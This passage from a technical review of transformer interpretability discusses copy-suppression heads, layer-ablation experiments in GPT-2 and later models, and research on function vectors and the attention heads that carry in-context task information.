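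They also tested whether the heads copy names in general. They took the vector at each name's position after the first MLP and passed it through a head's OV circuit, the final normalization and the unembedding. They then checked whether the same name had one of the five highest logits. It did in over 95% of cases for all three name movers, compared with under 20% for an average head.

Backup name movers take over from the main name movers when those are ablated. *Copy Suppression* shows that the backups attend less to a name when the main name movers are already predicting it. A late head's attention pattern in a normal run can therefore be a poor guide to what it is able to do. Some heads that look diffuse might be backups that are inactive because the main heads are working, although nobody has reported checking this.

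### Copy suppression

L10H7 lowers the correct name's logit in the same sentences, which seems a strange thing for a head to learn. *Copy Suppression* explains this as one case of a three-step process that the head carries out on all kinds of text.

1. Earlier components predict that a word from the text will come next. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier occurrence of that word.
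3. It lowers the word's logit, which leaves more probability for other words, such as "war".

The weights support steps 2 and 3. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, a token's own logit is among the ten that the head lowers most when it attends to that token. To test where the head attends, the researchers used a token's unembedding vector as the query, as if the model were predicting that token, and the first MLP's output for each token as the keys. The predicted token got the highest attention score for 95.7% of the vocabulary.

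They then removed everything else the head does. From each attended token, they kept only the part of the output that lowers the logit of that same token. They also kept only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the contributions of the rest with their means. The share of the head's effect that survived is

$$\text{effect explained}=1-\frac{\overline{D}_{\text{restricted}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean}}}$$

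where $\overline{D}_{\text{restricted}}$ is the average KL divergence between the normal predictions and those with the restricted head, and $\overline{D}_{\text{mean}}$ is the same quantity when mean ablation removes the head's whole direct effect. The result on OpenWebText was 76.9%. So if mean ablation moved the predictions by 0.010 nats, the restricted head would leave them 0.0023 nats from normal.

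Restricting only the tokens, and leaving the head's output otherwise intact, preserved 95.2% of the effect. In a 400-token text, 20 tokens therefore account for nearly all of what L10H7 contributes, and averages can replace the contributions of the other 380. The head's effect comes mostly from a few tokens, even if it also gives small attention weights to the rest of the text.

Direct logit attribution suits L10H7 because the head affects the loss mostly through its direct effect on the logits. The account leaves 23.1% of the head's behaviour unexplained and doesn't predict exactly when or how strongly the head suppresses a word. L11H10, the other head that lowers the correct name's logit, seems similar. When Wang and colleagues repeated their copying test with the sign of the output reversed, the two heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

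### The feature survey of layers 10 and 11

These heads are a small fraction of the 24 in the last two layers. Kissane and colleagues studied all 24 with sparse autoencoders, though less thoroughly.

| | Layer 10 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Features active at once, on average | 16 | 8 |
| Loss recovered, relative to zero ablation | 85% | 89% |
| Sampled features with a recognisable meaning | 80% | 63% |

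Features become more abstract up to about layer 9 and less abstract after that. Layer 10 still has fairly complex features, such as counterfactuals and statements about timing, while those in layer 11 are mostly grammatical adjustments and completions of common word pairs. The grammatical features give some support to the conjecture about syntax, which predicts roughly this. But the autoencoders show what the heads write, not why they attend where they do, so a grammatical feature could come from a sharp head rather than a diffuse one.

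Some heads have recognisable themes. Nine of the ten main features of L11H4 involve copying a single letter. L10H2 performs two unrelated tasks, copying digits from earlier in the text and completing web addresses. To confirm this, Kissane and colleagues ablated each head in layer 10 on examples of both tasks, and removing L10H2 hurt performance the most on both.

L11H3 is the most promising candidate for a useful diffuse head. The survey's notes describe it as tracking long-range context, possibly to adjust the model's confidence, though this purpose is only a guess. The head may not be diffuse, because a head can also track context by attending sharply to a few informative words.

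The survey's reconstructions fail to recover 15% of the zero-ablation loss in layer 10 and 11% in layer 11, and over a third of the sampled features in layer 11 have no clear meaning. Each percentage in the table's last row comes from 30 features. The 95% confidence intervals are about 61–92% for layer 10 and 44–80% for layer 11, so the difference between the layers could be due to chance.

### Removing and moving layers in GPT-2

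In *First Attentions Last*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2025) removed the attention from one GPT-2 layer at a time and found that perplexity rose far more for the first layer than for any later one. The first layer's attention output also had the largest gradient on all four datasets, so small changes to it affect the loss most. The last layer's attention is therefore much less important to GPT-2's average performance than the first layer's.

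Lad and colleagues tested whole layers, including the MLPs, on a million tokens of text. They deleted each layer in turn and, separately, swapped each pair of adjacent layers. Deleting the first layer or swapping it with the second was catastrophic, but either change did little harm in the middle layers.

The last layer gave a less consistent result. Swapping it with the layer before it ruined the Pythia models' predictions but largely preserved those of the GPT-2 models. Yet Lad and colleagues later write that removing or moving the final layer breaks the model, without repeating the exception for GPT-2. The abstract of the 2025 version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, also states that changes to the early and final layers do the most harm.

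These results are compatible if GPT-2 needs what its last layer adds but doesn't need that layer to run last. When the last two layers are swapped, the last layer's heads run without the output of the layer that normally precedes them, and that layer then processes the last layer's output. GPT-2's tolerance of the swap suggests that the two layers depend little on each other. Lad and colleagues suspect that dropout made GPT-2 more redundant, and that removing one of its layers does less damage because each has fewer parameters.

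*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) reports that removing layer 5, 13 or 15 from GPT-2 medium raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% or 5.4% respectively, which is roughly 0.05 to 0.06 nats of loss. Removing all three raised it by 22.3%, more than the 18% expected from compounding the separate increases.

Garcia also copied the weights of one layer over those of another and measured the KL divergence from the normal predictions. For each pair of layers, Garcia copied in both directions and kept the larger divergence. It was 0.036 nats for layers 4 and 5 but 2.60 nats for layers 0 and 1.

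The paper contradicts itself about the last layer. It states that 22 of the 23 adjacent pairs, all except layers 0 and 1, have a divergence below 0.10, which would include layers 22 and 23, but also that every pair involving layer 23 has a divergence above 2.0. The second claim agrees better with the paper's map of distances, where the layers near the output stand out. It needn't conflict with the swap results either, because a swap keeps both layers' computations, while copying weights eliminates one of them. Until someone resolves the contradiction, we can't use these figures to judge how distinctive GPT-2 medium's last layer is.

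### Removing layers and attention in later models

Garcia's results for two newer models also show that middle layers are the easiest to remove.

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | Layer 1: +23.0% | Layer 17: +2.5% | Layer 32: +11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Layer 2: +24.1% | Layer 11: +9.2% | Layer 25: +9.2% |

The percentages are increases in perplexity. Removing layer 6 of Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 73.9%, three times as much as removing layer 1, so a layer's position doesn't fully determine the effect of removing it. None of these tests removes the final layer by itself. Removing a set of five layers that includes it gave a perplexity of 77.7, compared with 25.6 when only the three early layers in the set were removed. The extra damage could come from the final layer or from layer 29, the other addition. The effects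 of removing early layers together are also erratic, since removing layers 1 and 2 did more harm than removing layers 1, 2 and 3.

Two other results differ on how distinctive the last layer is. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) found that deeper layers of the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models generally change the residual stream less than earlier ones do, but that the last layer changes its direction the most. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that deleting any single layer except the first raised perplexity almost imperceptibly. Both results could hold, since a layer can make a large change that has little effect on the prediction, but the second still conflicts with the damage that Lad and colleagues report for final layers.

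Whole-layer experiments can't separate the effect of a layer's attention from that of its MLP, and the large MLP outputs near the end could account for much of the damage. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) tested attention more directly by skipping it in the top layers and keeping the MLPs. Some models were surprisingly robust on questions about capitals, reading comprehension and news articles, but all models fell to chance on arithmetic exercises.

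The paper suggests that arithmetic requires attention throughout the model because every token matters to the answer. This suggests that the heads retrieve particular digits precisely more than they average broadly over tokens. Average perplexity also isn't enough to show that late attention is unimportant, because it may rise only slightly even when the model fails completely on one kind of text. However, the test removed attention from several layers together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the last one.

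### Three readings of late diffuse attention

Diffuse attention in GPT-2's last layers could adjust the predicted token frequencies to the document, correct the model's confidence, or be a side effect of the attention sink weakening. These explanations can overlap, and different ones may apply to different heads.

A diffuse head could adjust token frequencies very simply. Suppose it averages over *n* tokens equally and its OV circuit raises the logit of whatever token it attends to by *c*, leaving the others alone. If token *t* occurs $n_t$ times, its logit rises by

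$$c\,\frac{n_t}{n}$$

With *c* = 20, the logit of a name that makes up 3% of the text rises by 0.6, which multiplies the name's odds by 1.8. A head that responds to topics could similarly raise the logits of related words that haven't appeared yet.

Nobody has shown that a diffuse last-layer head in GPT-2 does this. The context features in the survey are compatible with it, and late OV circuits can copy, as the name movers do, but those heads select one word. The behavior may also be of little use, since layer 0 already writes an average of the recent text that later components can use.

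The evidence for confidence correction is better, but it comes from components other than diffuse heads. *Copy Suppression* argues that L10H7, a sharp head, improves the model's calibration, which is the match between its stated probabilities and how often it is right. Lad and colleagues found that MLP neurons that lower the probabilities of particular tokens are most common in the final layers of models including GPT-2. In some Pythia models, the predictions become less certain near the end of the network.

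A diffuse head could still help, because how predictable the next word is often depends on the whole passage. Legal boilerplate justifies more confidence than a list of passwords. The head could activate neurons that lower the leading logits, or it could lengthen the residual stream vector in a direction that favours no token, which would increase *S* and shrink every logit. With only two possible tokens, a 10% rise in *S* would reduce a logit lead of 3 to 2.73 and the favourite's probability from 95.3% to 93.9%.

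On the third reading, the heads have nothing particular to attend to, and their weight falls on the text only because the attention sink has weakened. Vig and Belinkov found that heads whose attention depends on content are less prominent in the last layer of GPT-2 small, which seems to fit this reading. But a head whose function is to average would also have an attention pattern that barely depends on content.

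Lad and colleagues compared the length of each layer's attention output with that of its MLP output. The ratio of attention to MLP falls with depth in all the models, but in GPT-2 it rises again at the end, which seems to be evidence against a residue. They speculate that it rises because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which might involve attention again as in the early layers.

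A long output isn't necessarily useful, though. When a head's weight moves from the sink, which has a short value vector, to ordinary words, its output gets longer even if no later component uses that output. Much of the output could be the constant part that averaging preserves. We would therefore expect the rise in GPT-2 whether the diffuse attention is a residue or computes a useful average.

Two interventions on the diffuse heads of the last layer would distinguish between the interpretations: mean ablation over many kinds of document, and patching from a different document with the same ending.

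| Reading | Mean ablation | Output from another document |
|---|---|---|
| Token frequencies | Loss rises, mostly on words typical of the document | Logits shift towards the other document's vocabulary |
| Confidence | Calibration worsens, but the top prediction rarely changes | Certainty changes, but the ranking of tokens mostly doesn't |
| Residue | Almost no change | Almost no change |

Another useful test would fix the attention patterns while leaving the values alone. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) does this by replacing a model's attention matrices with constant ones. If constant patterns did no harm in the last layer but mean ablation did, the heads would be doing useful averaging. If neither did any harm, a residue would be the most likely explanation.

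The last layer is a good place to run these tests because no later heads can compensate for an ablated one. The first step is to find out which of the 25 heads in layer 47 are diffuse on long texts with the first token left out.

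## Function vectors and the heads that carry them

A capable language model will usually continue the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, early: late, open:" with "closed". The prompt never states the task and the model's weights don't change while it runs, so the model has to infer the task from the three examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. The last word, "open", is the query, and a prompt with a query but no examples is a zero-shot prompt.

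The model can't copy the answer "closed" from the prompt, because it doesn't appear there. It has to combine the query with the fact that the task is antonyms at the final position, where it makes the prediction. Only attention heads carry information between positions, so some of them must bring the task information there. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of heads do this, and that the sum of their average outputs can make a model perform the task on an unrelated prompt. They call this sum a function vector.

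### How to extract a function vector

Todd and colleagues first studied the residual stream as a whole in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers of 16 heads. They averaged the final token's vector after layer 12 over many antonym prompts. When they added this average to the stream on zero-shot prompts, GPT-J gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The average therefore encodes the task to some extent, but it also contains everything else that earlier components wrote. Todd and colleagues then used activation patching to isolate the heads responsible.

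1. Collect a set of prompts $P_t$ for a task *t*, keeping only those that the model answers correctly. For each head *a*, average its output $a(p)$ at the final token:

$$\bar a^{\,t}=\frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t}a(p)$$

2. Shuffle the example outputs, so that a prompt might read "hot: late, big: cold, early: small, open:". The words are the same, but no rule connects them.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ and replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The change in the probability of the right answer *y* is the head's causal indirect effect:

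$$\text{CIE}(a\mid\tilde p)=f(\tilde p\mid a:=\bar a^{\,t})[y]-f(\tilde p)[y]$$

4. Average this effect over the set of shuffled prompts $\tilde P_t$ for each task, then over the set of tasks $\mathcal T$, to get the head's average indirect effect:

$$\text{AIE}(a)=\operatorname*{mean}_{t\in\mathcal T}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{\tilde p\in\tilde P_t}\;\text{CIE}(a\mid\tilde p)$$

5. Take the heads with the highest average indirect effects as the set $\mathcal A$ and add up their averages for the task:

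$$v_t=\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\bar a^{\,t}$$

6. Add $v_t$ to the residual stream at the final token of a different prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

Suppose replacing one head's output raises the probability of "closed" on the shuffled prompt from 0.04 to 0.10. The head's effect on that prompt is 0.06. If its effect averages 0.06 on antonyms and 0.02 and 0.01 on two other tasks, its average indirect effect across the three tasks is 0.03. All tasks use the same set of heads, so the vectors for antonyms and plurals differ only because those heads produce different outputs on each task.

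Because the examples and queries vary, averaging a head's output over prompts removes most of what is specific to any one prompt. The average keeps both the task-dependent part of the output and the constant part. The constant part largely cancels in step 3, since the head also writes it on shuffled prompts. But the function vector includes the constant parts of all the selected heads, and step 6 adds them to the residual stream a second time.

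The score also favours heads that help, because probability is a poor measure of harm when the right answer is already unlikely.

### What the vector does

Todd and colleagues tested five models, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, on more than 40 tasks. They selected 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, mostly in the early-middle layers, and roughly proportionally more in larger models, up to 100 in the largest Llama 2 model. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English–French translation, past tenses and plurals.

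| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples + vector | Zero-shot | Zero-shot + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only queries the model answers correctly with ten normal examples, so the vector restores over half of what the examples achieve in GPT-J and more than four fifths in Llama 2. The zero-shot results are stronger evidence, because a shuffled prompt still shows the format and the kind of word to expect, which is enough for GPT-J to get 39% right without the vector. On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2.

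The function vector from the selected heads also raised zero-shot accuracy more than the average residual stream vector did when added at the same layer of GPT-J (57.5% compared with 9.5%).

Adding function vectors in early-middle layers worked well across tasks and models, but the effect fell sharply in late layers. Todd and colleagues added the vectors at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, layer 15 of 44 in GPT-NeoX and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2. The vector seems to trigger computation in the layers that follow, because a vector that only raised the logits of likely answers should work at least as well near the output.

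A function vector contains more than a list of likely outputs. When Todd and colleagues passed the vectors straight to the unembedding, the capital-city vector gave names such as "Moscow" and "Bangkok", and the antonym vector gave words such as "lesser" and "wrong". The English–French vector gave nonsense, even though it does make the model translate. The team also built new vectors whose 100 most likely words matched those of the originals. With these vectors, zero-shot accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms and from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals.

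The vectors also work on prompts that look different from the ones they came from. Adding them raised GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0% across 20 other templates with different prefixes and separators. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed 'The word "x", means' with an antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it.

### Composing two tasks

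If function vectors represent tasks in a systematic way, it might be possible to build one for a new task by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for three tasks: copying the first item, copying the last item, and giving the capital of the first. They then calculated a vector for giving the capital of the last:

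$$v_{\text{last capital}}=v_{\text{first capital}}+v_{\text{last copy}}-v_{\text{first copy}}$$

The subtraction removes "copy the first item" and leaves "last" and "capital". The next table compares this method in GPT-J with ten ordinary examples and with a vector extracted directly from prompts for the combined task.

| Task, applied to the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
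|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Capitalised first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Capitalise the word | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| French translation | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

On capitals, the composed vector was nearly twice as accurate as prompting with examples. One reason may be that GPT-J is bad at working out this two-part task from examples but good at each part separately. Composition failed for translation and barely worked for antonyms. Todd and colleagues suggest that it works when one mechanism selects a word from the list and another transforms it.

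### What the heads attend to

At the final token, GPT-J's ten function-vector heads attend mainly to the example outputs, which are "cold", "small" and "late" in the antonym prompt. An induction head would attend to similar positions, because each output follows a separator like the one at the end of the prompt. But when Todd and colleagues tested the ten heads on repeated tokens in other contexts, not all of them behaved like induction heads.

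Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, examined how the examples combine, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. They calculated a function vector for each prompt rather than an average over many. To find what one example contributes, they blocked attention from the final token to all the other examples and extracted a smaller vector, $v_i$, from what remained. They then fitted the full vector as a weighted sum:

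$$v_{\text{full}}\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i v_i$$

The weights $w_i$ depend on an example's position in the prompt and are the same for every prompt in a batch. The weighted sum had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real function vector and explained at least 87.5% of its variance. Adding the sum to zero-shot prompts also produced most of the real vector's effect. So each example contributes its own estimate of the task, and the heads roughly add these estimates.

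On ordinary prompts, the heads divide their attention almost evenly among the examples, with some preference for recent ones. The normalised entropy of the examples' shares of attention stayed above 0.95. With ten examples, 0.95 is equivalent to an even spread over about nine. This measure treats each example as a single unit and ignores attention to anything else, so a head could score 0.95 while attending sharply to one token in every example.

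Attention became more selective when some examples were ambiguous. In a capitalisation task, for instance, an input that needs no change also fits copying. About two thirds of the examples in these prompts were ambiguous. In one past-tense task with ten examples, the three unambiguous ones received 61% of the attention on examples.

This selectivity depends on earlier layers, where later examples pick up information from the ones before them. When the researchers blocked attention between examples, the share of the unambiguous ones in that task fell from 61% to 32%, about what an even split would give. They then tested whether this earlier exchange improves the function vector by changing where the heads attend (the QK circuit) or what they collect (the values). If $F(q,v)$ is the accuracy that the vector produces, with 1 for activations from the normal run and 0 for activations from the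 blocked run, the contribution of attention is

$$\phi_{QK}=\tfrac12\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big]$$

and the contribution of the values has the same form with the roles exchanged. For example, if accuracy is 0.50 with both blocked, 0.60 with normal attention only, 0.52 with normal values only and 0.64 with both normal, attention contributes 0.11 and the values 0.03. In the actual experiments, attention usually contributed more than the values and was more consistently helpful.

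In the ambiguous prompts, replacing the query mainly changed how much total attention the examples received, whereas substituting examples from an unrelated task changed which examples the heads preferred. Capitalisation was an exception, because the query also helped determine the preference.

### Task vectors from the whole residual stream

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) reached a similar result by a different method in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. Todd and colleagues note on their project page that the two preprints appeared on the same day.

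Hendel and colleagues proposed that a model handles an in-context prompt in two stages. The early layers compress the examples *S* into a vector θ, and the later layers apply θ to the query *x*:

$$T([S,x])=f(x;\theta),\qquad\theta=\mathcal A(S)$$

Here $\mathcal A$ denotes the compression, not the set of heads above. The stages are hard to separate in a normal run because every layer has access to both the examples and the query, so Hendel and colleagues used two runs.

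1. They ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and saved the whole residual-stream vector at the arrow after layer *L*. The dummy kept information about the real query out of θ.
2. They ran the model on the real query alone, such as "Corn →", and replaced the vector at the arrow after layer *L* with θ. The later layers then had no examples to attend to.

The experiments covered seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters and 18 tasks with one-token answers. Testing each layer as *L* showed that an intermediate layer worked best. The procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of normal in-context learning, while the same models reached only 10–20% accuracy when given only the query.

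When Hendel and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B examples of one task and inserted the vector for another, the model mostly performed the second task.

| Task in the examples | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the examples' task, normal run | Accuracy on the vector's task, after insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Convert to upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
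| Past tense | "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Differences in method and tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with the 9.5% accuracy that Todd and colleagues got from the whole stream. Hendel and colleagues replaced the stream vector instead of adding to it, used the vector from a single set of examples instead of an average, and chose the best layer for each model. The two groups also tested different tasks. The low figure shows that adding an average of the whole stream is a poor way to transfer the task, not that the stream lacks it.

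A function vector is more useful than a task vector for questions about particular heads, because it can be used to identify the heads that supplied the task. A task vector combines everything that heads and MLPs have written at that position, without showing which heads supplied the task. Hendel and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't explain how the model forms or uses the task vector.

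### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before function vectors, induction heads were the leading explanation of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models, Llama 2 7B and all four sizes of GPT-2. They gave every head an induction score, measured on repeated random tokens, and a function vector score, based on its average indirect effect. They then took the top 2% of heads on each score, which is 24 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL.

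The two sets barely overlap. In seven of the models, no head was in both sets, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. Function-vector heads were slightly deeper in the network on average. But the scores are related, since in most models the heads in each set ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

Because of this correlation, ablating one kind of head can also remove some of the other. So when Yin and Steinhardt ablated function-vector heads, they excluded the top 2% of induction heads, and vice versa. They mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks they had not used to select the heads.

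Without the protection, removing either induction heads or function-vector heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads did. With it, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters hurt accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. The gap between the two kinds widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, they mattered about equally.

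The protection is incomplete because it covers only the top 2% of heads for induction. Ablating function-vector heads could still remove many heads with fairly strong induction behaviour, such as those at the 95th percentile, and this might account for some of the damage. But ablating induction heads also removes heads with fairly high function-vector scores, and in the larger models that did little harm.

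Olsson and colleagues' earlier results for induction heads used a different measure of in-context learning, the drop in loss from the 50th token of a text to the 500th. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference, and it reflects how much a long context helps prediction in general. In models with 345 million parameters or more, ablating induction heads reduced this difference more than ablating function-vector heads did, so each kind of head matters more for a different ability. The gap between the two ablations narrowed as model size increased.

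The token-loss difference can also be misleading. Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most other heads seemed to increase it, and suggested that damaging ordinary prediction leaves more tokens that context can help predict.

In Pythia's training checkpoints, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores started with high induction scores, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

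They consider two explanations. Induction may be an early stage of the function-vector mechanism, which some heads stop using once they develop something more effective. This fits the finding that heads change from induction to function vectors but not the reverse, but it doesn't fit the function-vector heads that never showed induction. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores may fall as their attention becomes more varied. This would explain the correlation, but makes it harder to explain why ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores does so much damage. Removing induction heads during training would help decide between the two, because function-vector heads might then fail to develop if the first explanation is right.

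Accuracy on few-shot prompts started to rise when induction heads formed, long before function-vector heads appeared, so something other than mature function-vector heads must produce the first gains. Yin and Steinhardt think it could be induction. They ablated heads in the finished models, so their results don't show how those models first learned to use examples.

Adding the summed function vectors from the top 2% of heads to prompts with shuffled examples recovered most of the lost accuracy in most models. The only reported exception is Pythia 2.8B, so the method appears to work in GPT-2 as well.

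### Instructions use mostly different heads

A model can also learn the task from an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested whether this produces the same function vector. They used the same procedure, with 100 prompts for each head's average and 25 for its indirect effect, except that instead of shuffling examples, they replaced the instruction with text that gave no information about the task: an unrelated string sampled from the model, a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task.

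The resulting vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had only 7 heads in common in the Llama-3.2-3B models and only 4 in the Llama-3.1-8B models. This is still more than chance would give, since two random sets of 20 from the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would share 0.4 heads on average.

The indirect effects for instructions were also smaller and less concentrated in a few heads. Davidson and colleagues call this a more diffuse representation, meaning that task information is spread over many heads, not that any one head spreads its attention over many tokens.

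Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone, which suggests they contain different information. However, adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some cases, so part of the benefit comes from intervening more strongly.

A further test selected heads using one kind of prompt and averaged their outputs over the other kind. Heads selected with instructions usually gave fairly good vectors from examples, while heads selected with examples did worse on instructions. Davidson and colleagues infer that the instruction heads also play a minor part in learning from examples. Instruction vectors work better in models with post-training, which teaches a model to follow requests, but they can also steer the corresponding base models, which lack that training.

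This procedure didn't find a common representation of the task when tested on about 50 simple tasks in fairly small models. Function vectors from examples may therefore be one of several ways a model represents a task, though these results don't rule out a common representation.

### How much a function vector depends on format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a similar dependence on how the prompt presents its examples. They presented seven relations, such as antonyms and causes, as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. In four Llama and Qwen models, the function vectors from open questions were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple choice for the same relation.

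They then looked for heads whose outputs depend on the relation but not the format. For each head, they calculated the similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts and checked whether the outputs were more alike when the two prompts had the same relation. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector. The top 20 heads for concepts and the top 20 for function vectors had only 0 to 4 heads in common, depending on the model.

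Function vectors and concept vectors also had different effects. In one test, Llama-3.1-70B had to complete "salty" after a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations. An antonym function vector extracted from open-ended English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French questions raised the probability of the first tokens of French antonyms, and the one from multiple-choice questions raised that of an opening bracket by 53 points. The antonym concept vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points across all three question formats. But concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors when the extraction and test formats matched, and they did very little on zero-shot prompts.

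Function vectors did work in 20 templates and in ordinary sentences, which seems to contradict this result, but those templates changed only prefixes and separators, and none turned the task into multiple choice. Opiełka and colleagues also checked whether their selection of heads depended on patching within a single format. When they patched outputs from one format into another, they still found the same function-vector heads and not the concept heads.

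Function vectors may be less tied to one language than these results suggest. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) reports that a vector taken from translating English into one language also promotes correct translations into several others. Removing it harms translation into those languages but not general performance. Part of the paper's evidence is how far the right word rises in the model's ranking, but a word that rises from 10,000th to 5,000th place is still an unlikely answer. The tests also cover only three models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

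*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies a set of "lexical task heads" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Like concept heads, these heads represent tasks and are largely different from the top 20 function-vector heads.

### Tasks where one vector fails

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes tasks that a single task vector can't handle, where the prompt mixes examples in both directions, such as "France → Paris" and "Tokyo → Japan". Llama-7B with ten examples often did as well on these mixed prompts as on either direction alone. The task vector worked for each direction separately but gave near-random predictions, about 50%, on the mixed prompts.

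The paper explains this with a simplified transformer in which an inserted vector acts like a single example. Such a vector can produce only a rank-one map, which sends every input to a multiple of one fixed vector. If *x* and *y* point in different directions, no such map can turn *x* into *y* and *y* into *x*.

The argument is less conclusive for real models because their later layers are not linear. Antonyms also go in both directions, since "hot" gives "cold" and "cold" gives "hot", yet the antonym function vector has a large effect. Perhaps a single vector is enough if the model already has one rule that covers both directions. The country and capital prompts instead require the model to choose between two rules depending on the query. Hendel and colleagues had warned that more complex tasks might need more than one vector.

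Some failures depend on the model as well as the task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors reached at least 0.90 accuracy on 9 of 12 tasks in an instruction-tuned Gemma-2 model, but only 0.36 on reversing a text's sentiment. On capitalisation, they reached 1.00 in that model but 0.06 in the base version of Mistral.

The same paper compares these results with those of the logit lens, a method that applies the unembedding to vectors from earlier layers. In Gemma-2, the logit lens scored 0.08 on giving a word's first letter, while the function vector scored 1.00. For sentiment, the logit lens scored 1.00 and the vector 0.36. The first-letter result agrees with the finding that the English–French vector works despite decoding to nonsense.

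### Heads that work against the right answer

The standard procedure selects heads that support the right answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, also looked for heads that oppose it. The tasks were number rules, such as answering A if two numbers sum to more than 7 and B otherwise, with four examples in each prompt. Wang chose candidate heads in three Pythia models by direct logit attribution rather than average indirect effect, and kept those with a clear effect in either direction. Wang calls the heads that support the answer "writers" and those that suppress it "cancellers".

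Zero-ablating the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task type. In one combination, ablating the writers lowered the right answer's advantage in log-probability by 0.25 nats and ablating the cancellers raised it by 0.29, but ablating both left it unchanged. Ablating all the task-related heads together can therefore make them look unimportant even when they have strong opposing effects.

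Writers gave 34–52% of their attention to the example answers, and cancellers gave 9 to 17 percentage points less. Cancellers attended more than writers did to the commas and spaces that format the prompt, but most of their suppressive effect came from the content of the examples and the query.

The gains from removing cancellers are modest, and the models were already bad at these tasks. With zero ablation, the largest gain took accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%, where guessing would give 50%. With mean ablation, the change ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 7.4. One group of cancellers suppressed the right answer on a number rule but supported it on antonyms, so cancellers aren't harmful in general. Because Wang selected the heads differently, some of them might not qualify as function-vector heads under the original procedure.

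## Whether diffuse heads supply the function vectors

The hypothesis that diffuse heads compute function vectors contains three claims, and any of them could be false while the others hold.

- **Content:** what a diffuse head writes differs from task to task, so it identifies the current task.
- **Use:** later components use that difference to perform the task.
- **Selectivity:** removing the head harms the task more than it harms ordinary prediction.

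For example, a head could write one vector on antonym prompts and another on capital-city prompts without any later component using the difference. Or later layers could use the head's average on all text, in which case removing it would harm both task performance and ordinary prediction.

The hypothesis also has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the outputs of diffuse heads are among the terms summed to form the function vector. In the weak version, early diffuse heads supply averages that reflect the topic, language or format, and middle-layer heads use those averages to form the vector.

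### Why averaging could extract a task

A task is a property of the whole prompt. The example "hot: cold" fits both "give the antonym" and "name another word about temperature", and it takes further examples to rule out the second. Averaging the examples would keep the task they share and reduce what is specific to each, just as averaging words brings out a topic.

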